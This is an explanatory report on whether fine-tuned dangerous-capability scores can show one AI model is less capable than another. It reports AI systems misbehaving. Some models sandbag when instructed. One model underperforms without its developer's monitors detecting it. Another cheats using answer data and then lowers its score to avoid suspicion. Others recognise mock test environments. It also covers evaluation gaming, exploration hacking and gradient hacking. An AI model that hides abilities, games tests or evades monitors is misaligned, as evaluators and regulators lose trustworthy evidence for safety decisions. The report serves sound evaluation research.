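# Can fine-tuned test scores show that one AI model is less dangerous than another?

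## Capability tests, elicitation and deliberate underperformance

A dangerous-capability test measures how well an AI model performs tasks that could help someone cause serious harm, such as planning work with a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests on language models before release, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Asking a model the test questions and counting the right answers often understates its ability. Many evaluators therefore fine-tune the model first, which means training it on examples of the task, and treat the resulting score as the most it can do. Some then compare two such scores and conclude that the model with the lower one is less dangerous. Ranking two models in this way needs different support from the claim that one model stays under a fixed danger threshold.

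### The tests and their uses

The cheapest capability tests are sets of questions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* describes how evaluators prompt a model with hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically, which is easy when the questions are multiple-choice. Biology tests now go well beyond this format. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests in which a model writes a laboratory protocol or troubleshoots an experiment. Models now outperform PhD-level experts on these tests.

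Cyber tests often have the model carry out tasks on a computer. In InterCode Capture the Flag, which Bloom and Cooney of AISI describe in a research update, the model gets a command line, a Python interpreter and some files. It has to work out and submit a hidden string of text, called the flag. The score is the share of tasks in which it submits the correct flag.

Developers commit in advance to stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed some level of capability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) calls this a conditional safety plan. For example, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI judged that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its framework, and responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting the stored copies and monitoring everything the model does with tools. Governments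 want the scores because testing gives them early knowledge of emerging risks, according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It adds that state evaluators can bring national-security expertise that companies lack.

All these uses require the score to be an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors it inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator constructs a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, gets the best performance out of the model on the proxy, and extrapolates back to the original risk. If the evaluator fails to get the best performance, the estimate of risk will be too low, however careful the extrapolation.

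### Possessing and exhibiting a capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, one that does not itself supply the skill. For example, if the task is translating single words from French to English, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. If a reasonable prompt that works exists but the evaluator does not know it, the capability is hidden from that evaluator.

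Prompting gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, defined here as its highest score under any reasonable prompt. Evaluators try only a few prompts, and the best score among those cannot exceed that maximum, aside from lucky guesses and leaked answers. Trying more prompts may raise the best observed score, but no number of failures proves that the next prompt would fail too.

Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing an ability excludes abilities that no prompt can elicit but that a little fine-tuning would easily bring out. Anyone who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, could still exploit those abilities. A score after fine-tuning is therefore meant to measure a wider range of abilities than their definition covers.

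Several things keep a prompted score down. One is the wording of the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Another is refusal, because developers train finished models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal scores nothing even if the model could have answered correctly. Even training meant to erase dangerous knowledge often only hides it, and people keep finding new "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the training. Missing tools also lower scores, since a model that cannot run a program will miss flaws it would find by running it.

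Drawing on earlier research, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* estimates that better elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have drawn out latent capabilities in models long after their release.

### From prompts to reinforcement learning

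Elicitation is any effort to make a model show its full ability on a test. The methods differ in what they alter.

Prompting changes a model's input but not its weights, so the effect disappears when the prompt is removed. For example, an evaluator may tell the model to break a problem into parts or to plan before answering.

Tools change the software around the model, which evaluators call the harness. AISI lists access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. These methods still leave the weights unchanged, but the test now covers a larger system than the model alone.

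A helpful-only version is a copy of a model that the developer has trained to comply with requests the finished product would refuse. Its weights differ from those of the released model, but the training is meant to change its willingness, not its knowledge. In July 2026, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to test whether the model could run an influence campaign on its own. The finished model kept refusing, which gave little evidence about its ability. The helpful-only copy fell well short of the capability such an operation needs. One copy can serve many different tests, but an outside evaluator can use it only if the developer provides it.

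Fine-tuning changes a model's weights for a particular task. In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator collects demonstrations, which are worked correct answers. The training program computes the probability the model assigns to each word of a demonstration, given the question and the preceding words, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those words more probable. After enough repetitions, the model produces answers like the demonstrations without any special prompt.

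The method depends on good demonstrations, which human experts may not be able to supply because a model may do best by working in a way no person would. Redwood Research cites RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, in which AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human participants. Training such an agent to copy people could make it perform worse.

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with a grader. The model attempts a task many times, a program or person scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI and other developers use the technique to build models that reason at length before they answer. It can find strategies that no demonstrator would think of, but it can only strengthen what the model has already produced, so it has nothing to strengthen if every attempt fails.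 Greenblatt and colleagues list this failure to explore among the ways fine-tuning can miss an ability the model has, and they add that a very large fine-tuning run can teach a model something new. A higher score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect ability the model already had or ability it gained from the training.

### Sandbagging

Most of the shortfalls described so far are accidental, and evaluators call them under-elicitation. Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation, and either the developer or the model itself can initiate it. Greenblatt and colleagues compare sandbagging by a developer to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. A model sandbags when it recognises a dangerous-capability test and does badly on purpose because a low score serves some goal it acquired in training.

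Some underperformance is hard to call "strategic" because nobody planned it, but the evaluator sees the same low score as if it were deliberate. Taylor and colleagues describe a developer who tries to delete a dangerous skill with a shallow method, or who trains a model to stop refusing openly and ends up with hidden underperformance instead.

The distinction does affect which remedy will work. Redwood Research argues that an aversion to harmful tasks tends to show up throughout helpful-only training, as long as that training includes some dangerous tasks, and so the training tends to remove it. But a sandbagging model might underperform only on the few tests with the greatest consequences, and general training would then not correct it. In that case, the evaluator has to fine-tune on the kind of task in the test, so that doing badly raises the training loss and training shifts the weights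 away from that behavior.

Confirmed natural cases of sandbagging are scarce, so researchers study it with model organisms, which are models they train to show a behaviour so that they can test methods against a known truth. The usual model organism for sandbagging is a password-locked model, which performs well only when its input contains a certain string or cue.

### What evaluators have seen in real models

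Models can deliberately underperform when told to. In tests that Bloom and Cooney present, Meta's openly available Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct solved 46% of 78 InterCode tasks normally and 26% when instructed to hide its abilities. Models from 2026 do this more skillfully. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed, lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9%, and that it could underperform without OpenAI's monitors detecting it.

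There is less evidence that models underperform deliberately without being asked to, and it comes mostly from contrived settings. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which some models underperformed strategically as part of wider scheming that nobody had asked for; Taylor and colleagues describe the scenarios in that work as crafted. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested inputs designed to make models more aware that they were being tested. These inputs increased strategic underperformance but had little effect on tasks that required working code. On those tasks, models wrote in their reasoning that they would sandbag and then produced correct code, so a stated intention to underperform is weak evidence that a score was lowered.

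AISI researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read 2,700 transcripts of AISI's cyber and autonomy tests from January to March 2025 for signs of deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), awareness of being tested, and refusal. It flagged 12 transcripts for sandbagging, but the researchers read them and judged all 12 to be false alarms. They confirmed two of the 17 flags for test awareness and three of the 16 for refusal, and described the refusals as "soft".

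In one instance of evaluation awareness, the model's task was to rent and connect to a virtual machine. After repeated connection errors, it found the files that simulated the web, identified the environment as a mock-up, and searched the configuration files for the answer, but did not find it. This was an attempt to score higher by cheating, which is the opposite of sandbagging.

How reassuring the 12 false alarms are depends on how well the monitor detects sandbagging. In a trial on about 100 fabricated transcripts, it caught 84% of the sandbagging. But the instructions used to create the sandbagging cases told the model to be explicit about the flaws it was inserting and to leave notes on its strategy, so the 84% measures how well the monitor catches a model that largely states what it is doing. Bloom and Cooney acknowledge that a model that kept its intention out of its written reasoning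 could have escaped detection, but they guessed that models at the time could not do this reliably.

That guess is harder to make in 2026. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's, and concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has also risen. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed this awareness significantly more often than earlier models, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose findings appear in the OpenAI card, found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo was testing for deception and sabotage rather than dangerous skills, but recognising a test is one of the things a model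 would need to do in order to sandbag.

A developer's own testing of a real model also produced one possible case. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a run in which the model found the answer data for a prediction task and trained unfairly accurate predictors on it. It then submitted one with an error of 0.89 instead of nearly zero "so as to appear less suspicious". The model lowered its score on purpose, but it did so to hide its cheating, so the episode is poor evidence that models conceal dangerous skills from testers.

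### Comparing two fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a model on the kind of task used in the test appears to address both accidental underperformance and sandbagging, because it does not rely on finding the right prompt. Taylor and colleagues recommend it to developers as a short-term measure against possible sandbagging. Developers also argue that a model is safe by ranking it against other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison does not establish how dangerous either model is.

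An evaluator fine-tunes models A and B on the same demonstrations, then tests both on questions that were not in the training data. Suppose A scores 62% and B scores 48%. The evaluator reports that B is less capable than A, and a developer or regulator who already accepts A may then release B without further safeguards.

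## What must be true for a lower score to mean a less capable model

Let A now be the model with the lower score and B the one with the higher. The evaluator wants to conclude that A is also the less capable model. A post-elicitation score, the score a model reaches once the evaluator has finished eliciting, can miss the model's true capability in either direction. It is too low by the residual elicitation gap, g, which is the ability the model still has but does not show. It is too high by the taught gain, t, which is the part of the score that the fine-tuning taught. This gives

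s = c − g + t

where s is the score and c is the true capability, both in percentage points on the same test. The true capability is the score the model would get, before any fine-tuning, if it used all the ability it had. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) defends a similar definition, on which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Neither g nor t can be negative. If fine-tuning damages an ability, the loss counts towards g, because the original model still has it.

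### Deriving the condition

Writing the equation for each model and subtracting gives B's true lead over A:

c_B − c_A = (s_B − s_A) + g_B + t_A − g_A − t_B

The evaluator observes only the difference in scores. Two of the four unknowns, g_B and t_A, can only make B's true lead larger, so the worst case sets them to zero. The scores therefore certify that A is weaker only if

s_B − s_A > g_A + t_B

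The evaluator rarely knows g_A or t_B exactly and has to estimate an upper limit for each. Sampling error, the chance variation in a score based on a limited number of questions, increases the required lead further.

Suppose A scores 52% and B scores 60%, so B leads by 8 points. The table shows four invented cases, all with g_B and t_A set to zero.

| A's hidden ability (g_A) | B's taught gain (t_B) | A's true capability | B's true capability | Less capable model |
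|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 55 | 58 | A |
| 7 | 4 | 59 | 56 | B |
| 9 | 0 | 61 | 60 | B |
| 0 | 9 | 52 | 51 | B |

Either error alone can reverse the ranking. But a sum above 8 does not prove that the ranking is wrong, and we could not tell from the scores alone whether it is. If B's score in the second row were also 5 points too low, its true capability would be 61 and A would still be the weaker model.

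Because g_B drops out of the condition, eliciting B badly only understates B's lead. Staff time and computing power are therefore most useful for eliciting A, the model claimed to be weaker. But a developer that wants to show its new model is weaker than a rival's has an incentive to put less effort into eliciting its own model, since every point it fails to elicit widens the rival's apparent lead.

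If the two gaps were equal and the two taught gains were equal, they would cancel, and the order of the scores would be the true order. Giving both models the same demonstrations and the same computing power does not guarantee equal gaps. Five hundred demonstrations might bring out all the ability of a model that merely answered in the wrong format, but leave much of a sandbagging model's ability hidden.

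An evaluator also cannot assume that a gap measured in one model applies to another. Suppose researchers know a model's true capability and find that fine-tuning recovers all of it, so its gap is zero. If that model is B, its gap is not part of the condition. If it is a third model, the result is evidence about A only to the extent that A's ability is hidden in a similar way.

### Keeping B's taught gain small

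Taylor and colleagues' auditing game at AISI showed that training can raise the scores of honest models too, so the evaluator cannot assume that t_B is zero. Comparing scores before and after training does not reveal t_B. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start from the same score, and that fine-tuning can improve both. They measure how much predictive information the model takes from the training data.

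The method uses the model's loss on each training answer, measured in bits just before the model trains on that answer. The loss is high when the model gave the right answer a low probability. Adding up these losses and subtracting what the finished model would lose on the same number of new questions gives the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (total loss on the n training answers, each before training on it) − n × (finished model's average loss on new questions)

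Suppose a training set has 100 questions with four options each. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 2 bits per answer. Two models start at that loss and finish at 0.2 bits. One makes the whole improvement after five questions, so its EDL is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The other improves steadily over all 100, so its EDL is about 90 bits. The two could have identical scores before and after training, but the second took in about ten times as much information, which suggests that training taught it the task.

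*Bits That Count* reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Sometimes a single example is enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of a performance gap. These results favour very light fine-tuning of B, since ability that appears after a handful of examples was probably there already. An early jump in score can also come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The models they list have at most 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not carry over to the largest models. EDL is also measured in bits rather than percentage points, so it can indicate that a gain was mostly taught but can't give a value for t_B.

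The evaluator can avoid the problem by not fine-tuning B. A reasonable prompt teaches B nothing, so t_B is zero, though B's score will probably be lower and its lead smaller. A can be trained as much as the budget allows, because anything it learns only makes it harder to conclude that A is less capable. If a heavily trained A still scores below a B that was only prompted, only g_A could still make the ranking wrong. Treating the models unequally supports the ranking more strongly than running the same procedure on both.

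### If attackers can fine-tune the model

The definition of c so far leaves out anything that training teaches. That suits a model that stays on the developer's servers and that no outsider can train. It does not suit a model with published weights, because an attacker can run the same fine-tuning as the evaluator and will have whatever skill it teaches. Capability then means the highest score an attacker could reach, training included. B's taught gain becomes part of B's capability, and the condition changes to

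s_B − s_A > g_A

The condition now has one fewer term, but g_A also includes anything a longer or better training run could still teach A. In the last row of the table, B's true capability was 51 because training had taught it 9 points. Under the wider definition, B can reach at least 60. A scored 52, so it is the weaker model unless some attacker could raise its score by 8 points or more. The same two scores therefore support opposite rankings, depending on who can train the models.

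The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, describes elicitation as work towards measuring the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". This wording is closer to the wider definition, but it doesn't specify how much training to include. Under the Code, a developer need not publish a summary of its risk report for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", so a comparison between models can reduce what the public learns. For these comparisons, "model" means a single version, and a fine-tuned copy counts as a different version. A comparison of two released versions therefore doesn't automatically cover the versions attackers could make by fine-tuning them.

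Capability also depends on how many attempts a user can make. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, note that a language model gives some probability to a vast number of possible answers, so being able in principle to produce the right one means little. They instead consider what a model can produce with limited sampling, search and computing power. In their terms, training that makes such answers more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new answers within those limits is capability creation.

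Gains from elicitation can be very large. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best achievable result under that penalty multiplies the odds of a right answer against a wrong one by exp(r/β), where r is the extra reward for being right. Suppose r is 1 and a model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts. Training can then raise the success rate to about 13% if β is 0.2, or about 96% if β is 0.1. A test that allows one attempt per question would show a huge improvement, but someone who could make thousands of attempts and recognise the right answer had the ability from the start. An evaluator who ranks A and B therefore has to define capability using the same number of attempts for both.

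### Having an advantage over later users

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a person could get out of a model by fine-tuning it or building tools around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model might behave if something in real use triggers behaviour that did not appear in testing, which could happen if the model had been sandbagging.

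For the human bound, the evaluator compares the testers with the attackers they represent. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team (a group that plays the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably have more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists it represents. The team would not outmatch the whole open-source community, but it can repeat the tests with any better methods that community publishes. Repeating the tests helps as long as the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can then still respond to a worrying result.

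After a model's release, many more people will try to bring out its abilities, and they will have longer to do it. An evaluator can therefore get a reasonable upper bound on those abilities before release only with an advantage that later users lack. A helpful-only version of the model is one such advantage. Permission to fine-tune is another, unless later users can fine-tune the model too. In that case, the evaluator needs better demonstrations, more computing power or more skilled staff than those users have.

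To rank A below B, the evaluator needs this advantage only over A's future users. If B completes a task without having been taught it, B can do that task, even if the evaluator was poorly equipped.

### Whether fine-tuning removes underperformance

Generalization-bounding elicitation has to deal with a model that may be holding back. Redwood Research breaks the case for fine-tuning into two claims. The first is that a model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, so that training works against this behaviour. The second is that training then removes the behaviour. A ranking needs both claims to hold for A, but neither for B.

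Redwood Research makes a good argument for the second claim. It argues that "do not sandbag" is as simple a rule as "do not refuse", which a model can learn from very few examples. This is consistent with the experiments on EDL, where models needed little data to show abilities they already had.

The first claim can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. One task measures whether the model would collude with other AI systems, and the model sandbags only on that one. That task has a 50% chance of landing in the test set, in which case the model is never trained on the task it sandbags.

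Developers may also make the two sets different on purpose, to avoid teaching the skill they want to measure. Redwood Research's example is a model that evades safety testing by behaving badly only when it sees the year 2024. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn that trick from examples, so success after such training would reveal little. Reducing the overlap keeps the taught gain low, but it also makes it easier for the model to sandbag only on the test. An evaluator ranking two models can use plenty of overlap for A, where a taught gain does no harm, and little for B.

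Longer answers create another difference between training and testing. In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each word of a demonstration someone else wrote, while in the test it continues its own text. A model that can tell its own text from someone else's could imitate the demonstrations well in training and still do badly in the test. Redwood Research suggests mixing human and AI passages at irregular points, so the model cannot predict whose words come next. Evaluators can also watch for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it writes them.

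The second claim fails if the training does not penalise underperformance. If human demonstrators are weaker than the model, it can lower its loss by copying them without doing its best work. Reinforcement learning with human graders has the same weakness when the graders cannot tell a mediocre attempt from an excellent one. People can compensate for a while, for instance by spending a week on a demonstration of something the model does in five minutes. Weak demonstrators especially distort a ranking when their skill lies between that of the two models. If A is better than they are and B is worse, the same demonstrations can hold A back and teach B, and both effects make A look weaker relative to B than it is.

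Some good strategies would not occur to a person. Redwood Research mentions steganography, which means hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. A model may be far better at some ways of doing this than at others, and people may not guess which. Even reinforcement learning may not cover all the possibilities.

Even with a good training signal, training may fail to bring out a model's full ability. Human demonstrations are expensive, and the developer may not be able to afford enough of them. If a model sandbags on very few tasks in a large set, the average loss barely changes, so training may not remove the sandbagging. Redwood Research also considers a model that learns on the job over a month, using an internal memory. Existing training methods work poorly over such long periods, so developers might be unable to train the model to show that ability.

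Two further failures can happen only if a model interferes with its own training. In gradient hacking, a model arranges its internal workings so that any change to its goals would damage its performance, which makes training less likely to change them. Redwood Research doubts that this works and expects that it would take very advanced abilities. In exploration hacking, a model under reinforcement learning avoids trying the strategies that would succeed, so training never rewards them. Someone who thinks of such a strategy can often counter this by telling the model to try it and checking that the model does.

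### Checking whether A is holding back

Fine-tuning does not have to be perfect if the safety margin is large enough to cover what it misses. With a fixed danger threshold, a developer can create that margin by stopping well below the threshold. In a ranking, the margin is B's lead, which the evaluator does not choose. B leads by 8 points in the example, so g_A and t_B must add up to less than 8.

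Redwood Research also describes evidence that would make sandbagging unlikely, such as evidence that the model cannot work out how to do it. When the essay was written, Redwood considered models barely capable of such reasoning, but this argument no longer works for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can underperform when told to without OpenAI's monitors noticing.

Scaling trends are more useful. If scores in A's family have risen smoothly with model size, a sudden shortfall in A would be suspicious, and a model would have difficulty choosing a false score that fits the curve. However, many abilities improve unpredictably even in models that don't deliberately underperform, and a normal trend for B gives no reassurance about A.

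Another check is the capability profile, the pattern of tasks a model passes and fails. Models usually do better on easier problems, so a model that fails easy ones and solves hard ones may be sandbagging. Sandbagging on only a few tasks makes the failures stand out, while sandbagging on many makes ordinary training more likely to remove the behaviour. The check is weak for tasks where nobody knows what a normal profile looks like. Redwood Research gives the example of a model manipulating its own internal activity to fool the probes that monitor it. A normal trend or profile also doesn't rule out an accidental gap, such as one caused by weak demonstrations.

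Some requirements apply to both models. The test must represent the same real danger for each, because B could be better at the test tasks while A is better at the harmful work they represent. The evaluator must also define capability the same way for both, with the same tools, number of attempts and access to training. Fine-tuning effort can differ between A and B, but a difference in any of these choices would change what the ranking means.

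Researchers can test the claims about elicitation on password-locked models and other model organisms, which developers design to underperform. Redwood Research accepts this as evidence but notes that a model that came to sandbag by itself might do so through a different mechanism. The method also works only up to a level of ability that researchers have already observed, since they need to know the right answer in advance. The evaluator therefore has to argue that any underperformance by A resembles the cases where fine-tuning worked.

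## Password-locked models: how much hidden ability fine-tuning recovers

Much of the evidence that fine-tuning brings out hidden ability comes from Greenblatt and colleagues, who in 2024 deliberately hid abilities in language models and then measured how much fine-tuning recovered. Anyone with the password to a password-locked model can measure its residual elicitation gap, because the password brings out the hidden ability. *Password-locked models*, a post from Redwood Research, suggests also studying these models to learn how well an organisation could hide what its own models can do.

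### Locking and unlocking a model

Locking a model requires a strong source of answers and a weak one. For coding, the strong source was Deepseek-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers from GPT-4. The weak source was Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. Pythia often made no real attempt at the problems, so the researchers first trained it to imitate the strong model, which it did badly. They then trained a fresh copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder on both sets of answers, so that it would imitate the strong answer if the password appeared before and after the question, and the weak answer otherwise.

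The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would respond only to the right one. On maths problems, neither prompts with up to ten worked examples nor two well-known jailbreaks unlocked the model. Only strings very close to the password did. Greenblatt and colleagues still consider these models a poor test of prompting methods, because they made no special effort to train the models to resist jailbreaks.

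To unlock the model, the researchers fine-tuned it without the password, on problems that had played no part in the locking. They kept a fifth of all the problems for testing. The score is the share of test problems the model gets right when it picks the most probable word at every step. The locked model's score without the password is the floor, and its score with the password is the ceiling. The share of the hidden ability that fine-tuning recovers is then

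(score after fine-tuning − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 10%, the ceiling 50% and the fine-tuned score 46%, fine-tuning has recovered 36 of the 40 hidden points, or 90%. The ceiling stands in for the true capability c, so the remaining 4 points equal g − t. If the training also taught the model something (t > 0), the residual gap g is larger than 4 points.

Greenblatt and colleagues did this for four tasks. MATH is a set of maths problems that require written reasoning, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from biology to law. In the critique task, GPT-4 broke a working program and explained the error, and the locked model had to give a similar explanation.

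| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Problems | High-quality demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,837 | GPT-4's solutions |
| MATH | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | 12,500 | GPT-4's solutions |
| Critiques of code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,726 | GPT-4's explanations |
| MMLU | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | 15,439 | Correct answers |

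### Results with good demonstrations

On code, MATH and MMLU, fine-tuning on high-quality demonstrations brought the models close to the ceiling. Where the answers were long, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. In a talk on the study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, Krasheninnikov (2024) reported that eight examples recovered most of the locked performance on MATH. The models probably learned almost nothing new from so few examples.

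When the researchers trained on a single demonstration, they repeated it 256, 512 or 1,024 times and reported the number of repetitions that gave the best average score on the test problems. An evaluator who wants the same result therefore needs a way to score many answers as well as one good example to train on.

Fine-tuning took a few hundred demonstrations to recover the hidden ability on MMLU. Each MMLU answer is a single letter, which gives the model much less information than a page of code does and is easier to memorise without learning anything general.

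On the critique task, the models never reached the ceiling, however many demonstrations they trained on. Reinforcement learning had made the strong source for this task better than fine-tuning on GPT-4's explanations could. When trained on the strong source's own critiques instead, the locked model came very close to the ceiling. Fine-tuning could therefore recover the ability, but GPT-4's explanations were probably poorly suited to what the model could imitate. Someone evaluating a real model would not have the strong source's answers to train on.

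As a control, the researchers trained the locked models on answers from the weak source, which the models were already imitating. This should not have changed their scores, but they rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The rise was small compared with the gains from good demonstrations, but it suggests that almost any further training can weaken these locks a little.

Later experiments disagree on how reliable fine-tuning is. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their method, which edits a model's internal activity, recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, and they report that fine-tuning did about as well on every model. But they trained these locks on only 160 to 240 questions, compared with several thousand for the 2024 MMLU lock, so the locks may have been easy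 to open.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on two locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The better of two forms of fine-tuning averaged 39% accuracy on the first model and 21% on the second. A prompt with five worked examples reached 58% and 51%, so fine-tuning left at least 19 percentage points hidden in the first model and 30 in the second. Fine-tuning reached 58% on a circuit-broken version of the first model, which blocks the hidden answers in a different way.

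That study used fine-tuning as a baseline for a rival method and drew the demonstrations from a pool of only 400 MMLU questions. A better-resourced attempt might have recovered more of the hidden ability. Results also varied widely between runs of the same procedure, so an evaluator who fine-tunes a model only once could easily get a low score by bad luck and mistake it for the model's limit.

### Demonstrators weaker than the model

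To test the effect of poor demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a general-purpose model that was worse at the tasks than the locked models were with the password. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but below their ceiling, often far below. Adding more demonstrations did not close the gap.

The locked models probably beat Llama-7B, whose answers they were trained on, because some of its mistakes are hard to imitate. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. A strong model trained on a weaker model's answers learns what the task is without copying every error. This training recovers only part of the hidden ability, because copying Llama-7B still lowers the training loss.

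Stopping the training early does not help much. In principle, a locked model could give good answers for a while before it learns to copy the weak demonstrator, but the researchers found this effect only on MATH with Llama-7B's answers, where it was small. They also gave some models a second password, which produced answers of middling quality. These models learned to match a middling demonstrator faster and more closely, so a model that is already good at imitating mediocre work may reveal less of its own ability under this kind of training.

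When Anthropic evaluated Claude 3 for weapons-related and cyber capabilities in 2024, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Based on the locked-model results, Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that if Claude 3 was hiding ability beyond the earlier model's level, this training could have missed much of it.

Good demonstrators are harder to find now than in 2024. On AISI's biology tests, even PhD-level experts may be weak demonstrators, as Llama-7B was here.

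### Training on one subject and testing on another

An evaluator may have demonstrations for only some of the problems on a test. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations from one part of a dataset and tested them on the rest. They divided MATH by topic and by difficulty, and MMLU by subject. They also locked one model on both code and maths.

Training a password-locked model on one part of a dataset usually recovered about as much hidden ability as training it on the whole dataset. On MATH, demonstrations from one topic worked just as well for the other topics, while on MMLU the result depended on the subject. Training on either code or maths also unlocked the other.

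Training on one subject unlocked others even when each subject had its own password. A model might need one password for algebra and another for geometry, and answer poorly if given the wrong one, yet training on algebra demonstrations still improved its geometry. These separate locks were weaker than a single-password lock, with models scoring higher without the password and lower with it. The paper suggests that answering correctly in general is a more prominent pattern for the model than answering correctly in one subject, such as biology, so training strengthens the general pattern.

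The language and notation of a problem can also act as the password. In another experiment, a model solved maths problems well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation. Fine-tuning on a few correct solutions in Spanish was enough to unlock the model.

A model might sandbag on a few test tasks that never appear in its training set. These results are encouraging on that point, because demonstrations from one subject brought out ability in others. But in each case the model was also underperforming on the subject it was trained on, so the results do not cover a model that hides only a single dangerous skill.

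### Reinforcement learning

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models without good demonstrations, using reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

In expert iteration, the simplest method that worked, the model answers 640 problems and is then fine-tuned on its 64 best answers. The fine-tuned model answers another 640 problems, and the process repeats for 50 rounds. Another method was iterated DPO (direct preference optimisation), in which the model writes two answers to each problem and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.

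Both methods recovered most of the hidden ability on code and critiques, but only if the locked model's answers without the password were good enough. The researchers varied the quality of those answers by training models to imitate Pythia models with 7 billion, 1 billion or 400 million parameters. Recovering the ability took longer when the imitated model was weaker, and sometimes failed. On MATH, for example, Pythia-1B is so weak that a model imitating it rarely produces a correct solution to reward. A model that had learned to output random text produced no useful answers to reward.

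Expert iteration depends heavily on how often the locked model answers correctly at the start. If it is right once in 100 attempts, it gets about six of 640 answers right, and all six go into the 64 used for the next round of training. About 10% of the training data is then correct, ten times the model's initial rate. If the model is right only once in 10,000 attempts, about 94% of first rounds contain no correct answers, and training mostly reinforces mistakes.

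Demonstrations too weak to bring out a model's full ability by themselves can still help start reinforcement learning if the evaluator can grade answers. The researchers fine-tuned some models on 16 answers from a mid-strength model before reinforcement learning, and these models often reached high scores in fewer steps. It worked best to stop this fine-tuning earlier than scores on held-out problems suggested.

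The grading has to be accurate, though. On code, the researchers also tried using GPT-3.5's ratings as the reward. Training sped up at first, but performance later fell because the solutions GPT-3.5 rated highest were not always correct.

All of these models were trained only to imitate a weaker model, not to resist further training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, April 2026) trained models to resist reinforcement-learning elicitation on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on related tasks.

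### Differences from natural underperformance

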